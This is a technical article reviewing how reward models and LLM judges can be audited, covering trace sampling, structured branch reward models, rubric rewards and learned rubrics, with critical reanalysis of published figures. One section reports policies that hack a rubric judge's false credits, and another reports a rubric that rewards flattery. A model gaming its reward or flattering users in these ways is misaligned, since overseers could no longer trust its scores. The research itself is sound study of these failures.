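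Other measurements are broadly similar. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated a case at temperature zero or inserted a random string. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The effect of temperature matters for judges such as DeepSeek-GRM, whose voting depends on differences between runs.

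*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined temperature 1 more closely, using two small OpenAI models and 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. Each model judged each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, and in the worst case 56% did. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so some of the changes may reflect position bias rather than chance. On these pairs, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50.

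The two papers define a changed verdict differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. If a judge picks A in seven runs and B in three, Yagubyan's measure gives 30%. Ayyagari's measure is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 21 out of 45, or 47%.

Yagubyan also reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested, though the test covered only ten questions. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also lists sensitivity to wording among the recurrent failures of judges that score against a rubric. The answer format can change scores too. An operator who rewords an instruction, even without meaning to change what it asks for, should therefore test the new wording as carefully as a change of policy.

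### How much of the reasoning anyone can read

An operator who knows that something is wrong would naturally look at the traces, but there can be too many for one person to read. Suppose that in one training step a policy writes 4,096 answers and the judge writes a 600-token trace about each. The traces total 2,457,600 tokens, or about 1.8 million words at three-quarters of a word per token. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 123 hours, or three working weeks, to read them. Reading the traces from 1,000 such steps would take about 60 working years.

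So people can read only a sample. If a share p of the traces contains a certain fault, a random sample of n traces includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Reading 300 traces takes about nine hours. If 1% of traces have a particular fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one, so sampling is a good way to find common faults and estimate how common they are. If only 0.1% have it, the chance falls to 26%.

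In the egg example from the last section, the judge overrated any answer that mentioned altitude, and at first only 2 answers in 1,000 did so. A sample of 300 would have a 45% chance of including at least one. If it did, the reader would probably see one sensible-looking remark about the boiling point of water and move on. Later, when every recipe mentioned altitude, any sample would reveal the pattern, but by then training would have rewarded it many times.

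A program can help catch this kind of fault by comparing word counts in the traces from one step to the next. "Altitude" will stand out as it spreads, even if nobody thought to search for it. Operators can also read selected traces, such as those where repeated runs disagree or the reward has jumped. They will probably find more faults per hour that way, but they can't use this selection to estimate how common the faults are overall.

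No sampling method will uncover a cause that is missing from the judge's traces, and reading explanations can also make people less careful. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find more flaws in summaries. Neither study involved people auditing rewards, and the models are old. The results may differ because a critique identifies a specific fault that the reader can check, whereas an explanation gives reasons to accept a conclusion. If so, reviewers would do better to treat a trace as a list of claims to check against the answer. That takes longer than reading, so the 123 hours is an underestimate.

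### Reasoning only when the judge is uncertain

Writing the traces is also slow. A language model can read its whole input in one pass, because the words are already there, but it writes one token at a time. A 600-token trace therefore takes about 600 passes, one after another, while a scalar reward model needs only one. If each pass took 10 milliseconds, the trace would take six seconds. Servers can write many traces at once, which raises total output but doesn't shorten the wait for each one.

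Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, propose a judge called E-GRM that skips the reasoning when it seems unnecessary. The model first gives five quick answers in parallel, with different random settings, and a program calculates how far they agree:

consensus = number of runs giving the most common answer / number of runs

If at least four of the five agree, the system outputs that answer and stops. Otherwise it writes several reasoning traces, and a small separate model scores them and picks the best.

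On MATH, a set of competition problems, 58% of cases needed no written reasoning. Xue and colleagues say that skipping it cut the average waiting time by 62% and the computation by 49%, but their detailed figures show smaller savings. Compared with reasoning on every problem, selective reasoning cut the time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds (35%) and the computation from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations (33%). The 49% is how much the computation rises if selective reasoning is switched off. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4% with selective reasoning.

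A reduction of a third is still useful, particularly if accuracy doesn't fall. But these problems have definite answers that a model can often produce immediately. The proportion could be quite different for open-ended judgments, such as which of two condolence letters is more tactful.

An auditor has no trace to check when the judge's quick answers agree. Agreement is a sign of confidence, but a judge can be confidently wrong. A judge that always prefers the shorter answer would agree with itself five times out of five, and E-GRM would record its verdict without any reasoning. The remaining traces would come from cases where the quick answers disagreed, so a sample of them would misrepresent how the judge usually decides. The separate scoring model chooses each of these traces, and it outputs only a number.

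If the model gave a verdict without written reasons, the operator could rerun the case and require them, but the new reasoning would explain the new run, and the original verdict might have had a different cause.

Tests that change the input still work without a trace. Zang and colleagues designed Reward Auditor for this purpose. It takes pairs of answers with a known preference and makes a realistic change, such as adding typing errors to the user's message or altering the format of the answers. It then measures how far the reward model's confidence in the better answer falls. The size of the effect is

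effect = average fall in confidence / standard deviation of the falls

If confidence falls by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4. The program then checks whether the fall could be due to chance. If typing errors made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a rise or a fall, so the program flips the signs of the changes at random many times and counts how often the average fall is at least as large as the real one. The reward model fails only if the fall is both statistically significant and larger than a limit the operator has set.

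An operator can learn from the result that typing errors weaken the judge, and can then correct the spelling in each case before it reaches the judge. But the result won't explain any particular verdict.

### A search engine that preferred the generative model

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the Structural Reward Model, argued that staff at search companies can't use a judge's free-form reasoning to find faults. In *SHE*, Jiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a policy to grade how well a product matches a customer's search, and compared versions trained without a reward model, with a scalar one and with a generative one. These scored 77.04, 77.31 and 77.66, respectively, on macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each grade and then averages across the grades, so that rare grades count as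 much as common ones.

The generative model leads the scalar one by 0.35 points on about 13,000 cases. Chance in the selection of cases could produce a gap of that size, so the result is weak evidence that the generative model makes a better teacher. Jiao and colleagues' other argument is that they could not identify the reasons behind the scalar model's scores, which limited their efforts to refine it.

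Their generative model is much more structured than most judges, though. The policy must work through five fixed steps, including interpreting the search, interpreting the product, and comparing their categories and attributes. The reward model judges intermediate steps separately, giving a short justification and marking each one correct or incorrect. Staff can count how often the policy goes wrong at each step, which is close to what Liu and colleagues wanted. Both teams want faults sorted under fixed headings, so they disagree less than it first appears. Neither has measured whether its design helps staff find faults faster.

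The system that produces customers' search results writes no reasoning. Only the policy runs live, and it generates a single token, the grade. This helps keep the response time below 400 milliseconds for 99% of requests. At the 10 milliseconds per token assumed earlier, that limit would allow at most 40 tokens, hardly enough for one of the five steps. Taobao's staff can read reasoning from training, but they have none to consult for a bad result that a customer sees.

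After the launch, the team had to trace a fault. Human assessors rated the new results as more relevant, but orders and sales fell slightly. The cause was an earlier stage of the search engine, which mostly supplied products that were relevant but had historically sold poorly. The policy had graded these products correctly, so even a complete and faithful trace for every grade would have shown no error in its grading. The team added personalised ways of finding products and a preliminary ranking based partly on the likelihood of a sale. Orders then rose by 1.26% in a four-day trial on 4% of traffic.

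## Side-branch models that produce named pieces of evidence

Staff at Taobao can count a policy's errors because its reasoning always follows the same five steps. The Structural Reward Model by Liu and colleagues instead uses separate side-branch models, each of which reads an answer and writes a short text about one aspect of it, such as its facts or its style. A scalar reward model then reads the answer and all the texts and outputs one number. Liu and colleagues presented the design in November 2025 in the industry track of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference.

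### Five branches and one scorer

To choose the branches, Liu and colleagues collected cases in which a reward model disagreed with people, traced each one to a cause, and grouped the causes. The table shows the branch they built for each group, an example, and the group's share of the faults in industrial use.

| Branch | What it examines | Example of a fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
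| Semantics | Whether the answer fits the meaning of the prompt | Treating "portable charger" and "power bank" as different things | 38.7% |
| Entities | Background on named things, from a knowledge graph | Missing the properties of graphene fabric | 22.1% |
| Facts | Whether claims agree with known facts | Overstated battery life | 15.4% |
| Quality | Variety and creativity | Repeated, similar recommendations | 13.2% |
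| Style | Whether tone and wording suit the prompt | Technical specifications in casual language | 9.8% |

All five branches start from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. To make training examples for a branch, a model first writes several candidate texts about a prompt p and an answer r. A judge then gives each candidate a quality score between 0 and 1, and the developers keep those that reach a set threshold. Finally, they use LoRA to fine-tune the branch to reproduce the surviving texts, by minimising the average of

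−log P(text given p, r)

Suppose the fact branch is learning from egg answer B, which gives four minutes as the time for a firm yolk. The candidates might be "Four minutes leaves the yolk runny, so the claim is false", "The cooking time is correct" and "The tone is friendly", with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.7, only the first is kept, and it is correct. If the judge mistakenly gave the 0.9 to the second candidate instead, the branch would learn from a false statement, because no step compares the text with a source.

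A lot therefore depends on the judge, but the paper is unclear about which model it was. Liu and colleagues describe a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but call it "o1" and link to OpenAI's much stronger model of that name. They acknowledge that filtering with a judge may introduce noise or bias.

Once the branches are ready, each writes a text t about every answer, and a program places the five texts after the prompt and the answer:

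x = p ⊕ r ⊕ t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃ ⊕ t₄ ⊕ t₅

The symbol ⊕ concatenates texts. The scorer converts x into a number and learns from preference pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry objective.

The advantage of this order over a trace is that a branch writes its text before any score exists, so the text can't have been written to justify one. The text can still omit the reasons for the branch's own finding. For example, the fact branch might pass an answer because it sounds confident, but not say so.

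### Two answers about caffeine

Liu and colleagues illustrate the design with a prompt about the health effects of daily caffeine. The better answer states that 300 to 400 mg a day may improve cognitive performance, mentions possible heart benefits, and cites the US National Institutes of Health. The worse answer states that coffee causes heart disease and bone loss, and cites a 1995 study in the "Journal of Old Medicine".

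A reward model without branches scored the worse answer higher, at 0.68 against 0.52. With the branches, the better answer scored higher, at 0.91 against 0.32. If these scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the better answer rose from 0.46 to 0.64.

The published table lists the branch texts under "without" and "with" branches, but they evidently belong to the two answers:

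| Branch | Text about the better answer | Text about the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Matches the prompt closely and reflects modern research | Relies on an outdated 1995 study |
| Entities | Coffee reduces the risk of cardiovascular disease | Coffee stimulates the stomach and intestines |
| Facts | Passed | Failed, because the study was retracted in 2005 |
| Style | Academic | Academic |
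| Quality | No repetition | No repetition |

An operator can see that style and quality probably didn't separate the answers, since those two branches produced identical text for both. But the evidence from the other three branches all favours the better answer, and the scorer outputs only 0.91 and 0.32, so the operator can't tell whether it relied on the retraction, the word "outdated", or the difference between "passed" and "failed".

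The headings also overlap. The semantics and fact branches both flag the 1995 study, so an operator counting semantic faults would include one that is really a problem with evidence. The entity text about digestion is irrelevant to the worse answer's claims about hearts and bones.

The retraction is also odd, because there doesn't seem to be a Journal of Old Medicine. If a branch produced this text, it made up a retraction, and the scorer may have rewarded the right answer partly because of a false statement. If Liu and colleagues wrote the example themselves, it doesn't show how the branches behave.

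### Benchmark results

The accuracy tests use the chat questions in RM-Bench, the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, and IFBench, a set of 444 answer pairs in which one breaks some of the user's stated constraints. The table shows the effect of adding branches to InternLM2-20B, a scalar reward model with 20 billion parameters.

| Test | Without branches | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, normal | 74.4 | 79.1 |
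| RM-Bench, hard | 26.1 | 47.4 |
| JudgeBench | 61.7 | 59.8 |
| IFBench, simple | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| IFBench, normal | 68.4 | 68.7 |
| IFBench, hard | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Overall, as published | 56.4 | 64.3 |

The largest gain is on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, but the new score is still slightly below chance (50%). On JudgeBench, whose pairs test knowledge, accuracy fell by 1.9 points even though the design has its own fact checker.

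The published overall gain of 7.9 points is too large. Liu and colleagues define the overall score as the average of the three benchmarks, with equal weight for the three parts of IFBench. Their own models' scores follow this rule, but the scores without branches match those that *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reported nine months earlier using a different average. With equal weights for both sets of scores, InternLM2-20B scores 59.7% without branches and gains 4.6 points with them.

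Peng and colleagues also tested models missing from the later comparison, including their own RewardAgent, which adds separate checks to a scalar score. The table shows overall scores for both papers, recalculated with equal weights.

| Model | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B, prompted | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B, with branches | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| InternLM2-7B | 52.0 | 55.5 |
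| InternLM2-7B, with branches | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, with branches | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| o3-mini, prompted (omitted by Liu and colleagues) | 62.8 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted (omitted) | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini (omitted) | 72.5 | 72.2 |

The apparently strongest result, Llama's rise from 11.3% to 60.8%, starts from a score that can't be a fair measure of its judgement. Guessing would get about 50%, and Llama scored only 2.6% on JudgeBench. To score that low by picking wrong answers, a model would have to identify the right answer nearly every time. More likely, most of Llama's outputs contained no verdict that the scoring program could read.

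Liu and colleagues then replaced this prompted model with a trained scorer, which always outputs a number. Skywork's scalar model, which is from the same family and the same size but uses no branches, has a recalculated score only 0.2 points lower. Training Llama as a scorer could therefore account for nearly all of the gain. The missing control is a Llama scorer trained on the same preference pairs without the branch texts.

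The claim to outperform generative reward models is even weaker, because the generative models in the accuracy table are general models prompted to judge, not trained to do so. Reasoning reward models such as RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model had appeared months earlier, and Jiao and colleagues, who built Branch-and-Rethink, treat them as a separate class. Even among the prompted models, the two that reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, do better than any version with branches once the averages are made comparable.

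### What happens when a branch is removed

Liu and colleagues removed one branch at a time to measure each one's contribution. Removing the fact branch had the largest effect, followed by removing the semantics branch. Removing any one of the other three lowered performance by 1.3 to 5.1 points.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar test on RewardAgent, which has two checkers. The fact checker finds where two answers disagree and gathers evidence on the disputed point. The constraint checker writes a short program to test requirements such as a length limit. They replaced each checker in turn with a simple request for a score from a language model. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

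| Change | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural Reward Model, no fact branch | −13.2 | −14.6 | −12.3 |
| Structural Reward Model, no semantics branch | −9.6 | −7.5 | −7.8 |
| RewardAgent, fact checker replaced | −19.1 | −15.3 | −1.9 |
| RewardAgent, constraint checker replaced | +1.6 | −2.0 | −15.1 |

RewardAgent loses points mostly where an operator would expect from the names of its checks. The pattern was less clear in a version built on smaller models, where replacing the constraint checker also lowered the RM-Bench score by 8.4 points. In the Structural Reward Model, removing the fact branch lowered scores on IFBench, which tests constraint following, almost as much as on the benchmarks about facts.

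The losses are also suspiciously large. A fall of 14.6 points on JudgeBench would leave any of the three models with branches at about 45%, but InternLM2-7B scores 56.2% and InternLM2-20B 61.7% without branches. Removing one text seems to do more harm than removing all five, which could happen if the scorer was trained on five texts and not retrained on four. The test would then partly measure how much an incomplete input worsens the scorer's judgments, not just how useful the fact check was.

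Even a clean ablation measures only a branch's average effect over many pairs. An operator may learn that the fact branch matters most overall, but a particular answer might still have lost because of its tone.

### A sum that an operator can read

RewardAgent combines its evidence differently. A language model called the router first decides which checks the prompt needs, and the system then adds the results to the score from an ordinary scalar model:

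reward = λ × scalar score + Σ wᵢ × checkᵢ

Peng and colleagues set λ and all the weights w to 1. For the egg question, suppose the scalar model gives answer A 0.4 and answer B 0.5, perhaps because B is friendlier. A passes the fact check and meets the one-sentence limit, so its reward is 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4. B fails both checks, so its reward is still 0.5. An operator can see that each check was worth one point and that the scalar model preferred the wrong answer. If tips are welcome on this site, the operator can set the weight of the length check to zero and calculate the new reward before running anything.

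That calculation is impossible in the Structural Reward Model because the scorer's weights are spread through a network that processes all the texts at once. But this network can also account for how findings interact. It might learn that a casual tone matters in a legal answer but not in a recipe, whereas a fixed sum would give tone the same weight in both.

RewardAgent isn't fully transparent either, because its scalar score comes without an explanation and the router can choose the wrong checks. When Peng and colleagues always supplied the appropriate check, accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 points on each benchmark. A named check can also be easy to read but rest on bad evidence. Access to a search engine lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%, which they suggest was due to irrelevant search results.

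### The industrial test

Liu and colleagues also tested whether policies improve when their rewards come from a model with branches. Their 1.8 million labelled preferences covered subjects such as mathematics, code, factual questions and creative writing. They started each policy from the same 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model and trained it with each reward model under three algorithms: Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. DPO trains a policy on preferred and rejected answers without using scores directly, but a reward model can choose the pairs.

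They then tested the policies on about 150,000 separate samples. The figures are percentages, with the ordinary scalar model's result before the arrow and the result for the version with branches after it.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Factual knowledge | Hallucination | Creativity | Complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.1 → 81.6 | 78.8 → 81.9 | 14.5 → 8.6 | 75.2 → 79.5 | 61.2 → 67.5 |
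| PPO | 81.7 → 84.0 | 80.6 → 82.1 | 15.1 → 8.8 | 77.8 → 81.7 | 62.7 → 68.9 |
| GRPO | 82.2 → 84.4 | 80.6 → 82.4 | 13.7 → 8.2 | 78.5 → 82.8 | 62.9 → 68.4 |

This is the best evidence for the design. All fifteen comparisons favour the branches, hallucination falls by roughly 40% under every algorithm, and the test set is too large for sampling error to explain gaps of this size.

But the comparison is only with a scalar model. Liu and colleagues timed a generative reward model on their industrial data and could have trained a policy with it, but they report no results from doing so. They credit the fact branch for the fall in hallucination, but they did not repeat the test without it. The improvement might equally come from the entity branch, which brings in outside knowledge, or from the extra computation.

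The test also measured only the quality of the policies' answers, not whether named branches help staff diagnose faults.

### Timings and two descriptions of the branches

The table shows the time each kind of reward model took to score 1,000 samples, in seconds.

| Reward model | Public data | Industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Structural | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| Generative | 92.5 | 106.1 |

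On these figures, the system with its branches takes about a fifth longer than a scalar model and is about four times as fast as a generative one. This is surprising for the system in the main text, where five 8-billion-parameter language models each write a passage one token at a time. Liu and colleagues attribute the speed to running the branches and the scorer in parallel. The branches can run in parallel, but the scorer reads their texts, so it can't start until the slowest branch has finished.

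The paper's appendix describes a different system that would fit the timings better. Its semantics branch is a fine-tuned version of sentence-BERT, a small embedding model, that outputs the cosine similarity between the prompt and the answer. The entity branch looks up each product's attributes and neighbours in a knowledge graph that takes in new listings every hour. Neither branch has to write text, so both could be very fast, but an operator would get a semantic similarity score such as 0.62 instead of a sentence about an outdated study.

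It is therefore unclear whether the caffeine example and the timings describe the same system. Liu and colleagues also don't specify the hardware, the length of the branch texts, or which generative model they timed.

The limitations listed in the paper include that the system needs more computation than a scalar model and that joining all the texts to the answer can produce very long inputs. Another is that designing each set of branches takes considerable expertise and tuning. A search company, for instance, may care about whether results are current and come from an authoritative source, both examples from the paper, but none of the five branches covers either by name.

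### Testing the branches on a single case

Separate texts make controlled tests easier than a free-form trace does. To find out whether the fact check decided the caffeine case, an operator could replace "failed" with "passed" in the text about the worse answer and score it again. If the score rose from 0.32 to 0.60, the fact check mattered. Liu and colleagues report no tests of this kind.

Other tools could help with the scorer itself. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests possible explanations for why one answer outscored another. In the first stage of its counterfactual tests, a language model looks for a proposed feature in both answers and copies up to five exact phrases as evidence. An operator could apply the same procedure to the branch texts. Nadaf provides tools for examining a scalar model's activations and tried them on two models from the accuracy comparison, ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter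 Skywork model.

In one later paper, some of the same researchers do measure a module's effect on individual cases. Gao, Liang and colleagues, in *DeCoRL*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, reuse the five branches with almost the same descriptions and add four more modules, for jobs such as calculation and checking logic. They calculate each module's contribution by removing its output:

contribution of module i = score of the full output − score without module i

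The system uses these contributions in training, but an auditor could use the same formula to examine a single score. The formula can mislead when two branches report the same fault, as the semantics and fact branches did for caffeine. Suppose the worse answer scores 0.32 with both warnings, 0.35 with either one removed, and 0.70 with both removed. Each warning's contribution is only −0.03, though together they lower the score by 0.38. To rule this out, an auditor would have to test combinations of branches, and five branches have 32 combinations.

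Gao and colleagues also state that the contributions can't add up to more than the full score. This is false when two modules are both essential. If the full output scores 0.9 and removing either module lowers it to 0.1, each contributes 0.8, for a total of 1.6.

Unlike the Structural Reward Model, DeCoRL includes a comparison with a judge trained to write critiques, DeepSeek-GRM. On RMB, DeCoRL's 14-billion-parameter version scored 72.0% and the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0%. On RM-Bench, however, DeCoRL's 32-billion-parameter version scored 80.8%, below the 83.9% that Jiao and colleagues list for RM-R1 at the same size. Working in parallel cut DeCoRL's response time on ten-step problems from 1,202 to 316 milliseconds, a nearly fourfold improvement, but raised the number of requests handled per second by only 68%, as one would expect if each request now occupies more hardware.

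Gao and colleagues also report large gains in diagnosis. Average debugging time fell from 23.4 to 7.3 minutes, and the accuracy of locating errors rose from 61.3% to 84.0%. Operators need measurements like these, but the article doesn't describe the faults, the people who looked for them, or how many cases they examined. It also gives the sequential baseline a score of 41.2% for identifying the faulty module, but that system isn't divided into modules, and the article doesn't explain what counts as one.

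DeCoRL shares three authors with the Structural Reward Model and tests a different system, so it isn't an independent replication. No other team appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of the original design.

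## Rubrics, named scores and sparse features

Like RewardAgent, some reward models end in a weighted sum that an operator can check. The terms can be yes-or-no checks from a rubric, named scores such as "helpfulness", or sparse features, which are patterns that a second network finds in the reward model's activations.

### A reward made of separate checks

For a rubric-based reward, the judge receives a prompt, an answer and a list of criteria with weights. It checks one criterion at a time and returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the checks as

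reward = Σ (weight × check) / Σ weight

Suppose the owners of the cookery site write three criteria for the egg question.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct cooking time | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps to one sentence | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Says what makes an egg easier to peel | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the owners later drop the length limit, A will get 5/7, or 0.71, and B 2/7, or 0.29. But the sum is reliable only if the checks are. If the judge believes B's claim about four minutes, B's reward rises to 0.7, even though the arithmetic is still correct.

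Adding points also lets an answer make up for a serious fault with easy points, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. A one-sentence answer that gives the wrong cooking time but mentions peeling would earn 0.5. With equal weights it would earn 0.67, the same as answer A. One alternative is to group criteria, so that an answer earns the group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

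In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a method from exam design to infer an answer's underlying quality from the criteria it passes and fails, as an examiner might infer a student's ability from easy and hard questions. A policy trained this way met criteria slightly more often than one trained on the usual sum (1.7 points on average), and the method can skip some criteria to reduce calls to the judge. But it gives more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, and these may not be the criteria the operator cares about most.

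### Who writes the criteria

An operator can use the same list of criteria for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with four criteria: correct, complete, concise and helpful. The policy did worse than one trained with rubrics written for each prompt. They attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question needs.

Their prompt-specific rubrics came from OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, which generated 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer. The medical set has about 155,000 criteria for 20,166 questions, so an operator who uses such rubrics will have checked only a sample and can miss errors. In one published example, a chemistry question is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, and the rubric gives 4 points for explaining this. The word seems to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers". An answer that pointed out the mistake could score lower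 than one that treated the word as real.

Still, these rubrics exist before training starts, and every answer to a prompt is scored against the same criteria. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM write new criteria for each judgment, so nobody can review them in advance. An operator who wants to change a criterion has to change the judge's instructions, with no guarantee that it will write something different.

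### What rubrics did for a medical policy

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote rubrics. The table gives the overall score for several kinds of reward.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer, no rubric | 23.9 |
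| Judge compares the answer with a reference | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9 |

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the exact sum. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. In their main comparison, it trained a better policy overall than adding up separate checks, which is the version an auditor can recompute. With 16 answers per prompt and about 7.5 criteria, separate checks also take 120 calls per prompt instead of 16.

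Removing the labels that weighted criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the main HealthBench tests, so part of the gain could come from policies learning to produce what that judge scores highly. Improvements on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, are harder to explain that way, but they were much smaller (up to 7% relative, against 31% on HealthBench).

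### When the checks are wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, later tested how far a policy exploits such a judge. They trained Qwen policies on separate checks and had three stronger models recheck the results. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its checks on medical answers.

During training, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits, by weight, early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's checks reached its best HealthBench score at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, though its reward was still rising.

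Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 33%, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. An operator can reduce the two-requirement errors by writing one requirement per criterion, but this requires more model calls.

Even with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubrics' points were for including something, and the formula deducts no points for faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

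*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly checks whether a criterion measures what it is written to measure. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit for meeting the requirement.

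They took 1,000 answers that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic remarks instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. So the required content made some difference, but most of the credit did not depend on it. Some answers may have had no required content to delete, but then the original credit would have been wrong too.

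In their own method, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. They also reword loose criteria, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

### Argo: finding a rubric for a model that has none

Many reward models already in use are scalar models with no rubric. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Argo (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), an OpenAI method that searches for a readable rubric to reproduce such a model's preferences.

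One language model writes candidate rubrics. A fixed reasoning model then uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers that the reward model has already scored. Reinforcement learning makes rubrics more likely if they bring the two sets of preferences closer, and earlier attempts go back into the prompt for the next round. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability p of being better and the judge gives it q, the mismatch is

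p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

For p = 0.8, the mismatch is 0 if the judge also outputs 0.8, 0.09 if it outputs 0.6, and 0.53 if it outputs 0.3. Argo therefore penalises a rubric much more for leading to the opposite preference than for getting the strength slightly wrong.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models for chat. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A) and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies (population B). For population A, the judge with a learned rubric picked the same answer as the reward model in about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics trained directly on users' choices reached about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out some of the noise in those choices.

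Population A's rubric ranked concrete deliverables, such as code and lists, above accuracy ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"). It also favoured answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident, which could teach a policy to flatter. Population B's rubric penalised invented details and extra tips, so egg answer B would probably have done badly under it. The rubric for a third reward model, which compared web pages, ranked layout above working functions, and that model did prefer a better-looking page with broken buttons.

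But a rubric that matches a reward model's preferences may not be the rule the model follows. At 76% agreement, the two still disagree on about a quarter of pairs, and random guessing would agree on half. A capable judge would also agree with the reward model on many pairs without a rubric, so the rubric doesn't account for all of the 76%.

A rubric could match all of a reward model's choices and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose the rubric is "prefers concrete examples", but the reward model counts items in lists. If concrete examples nearly always come in lists, the two rules will pick the same answers. To tell them apart, an auditor could write a list of empty generalities and a paragraph full of examples, and see which one the reward model scores higher.

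The two chat models also saw different prompts and answers, so some of the difference between their rubrics may come from the data. For population B, the best rubrics were among the least mechanical. Early rubrics had caps and penalties that were easy to misapply, while later ones dropped most of the weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing a bad criterion from a learned rubric and training a policy on the edited version would remove the corresponding behaviour.

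### ArmoRM and its nineteen scores

A reward model can also have named scores built in. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM adds a linear layer to an ordinary scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The layer was trained on about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets, and it turns the model's final activations into 19 scores, including correctness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability.

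A small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each score a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For the egg question, the gate might give correctness a weight of 0.7 and following instructions a weight of 0.3. If answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.8 for following instructions, and answer B scores 0.2 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.87 and 0.23. An operator can see that correctness accounts for 0.49 of A's 0.64 lead.

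The real formula has one more term. Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a share λ of the verbosity score from each:

reward = Σ gateᵢ × (scoreᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity)

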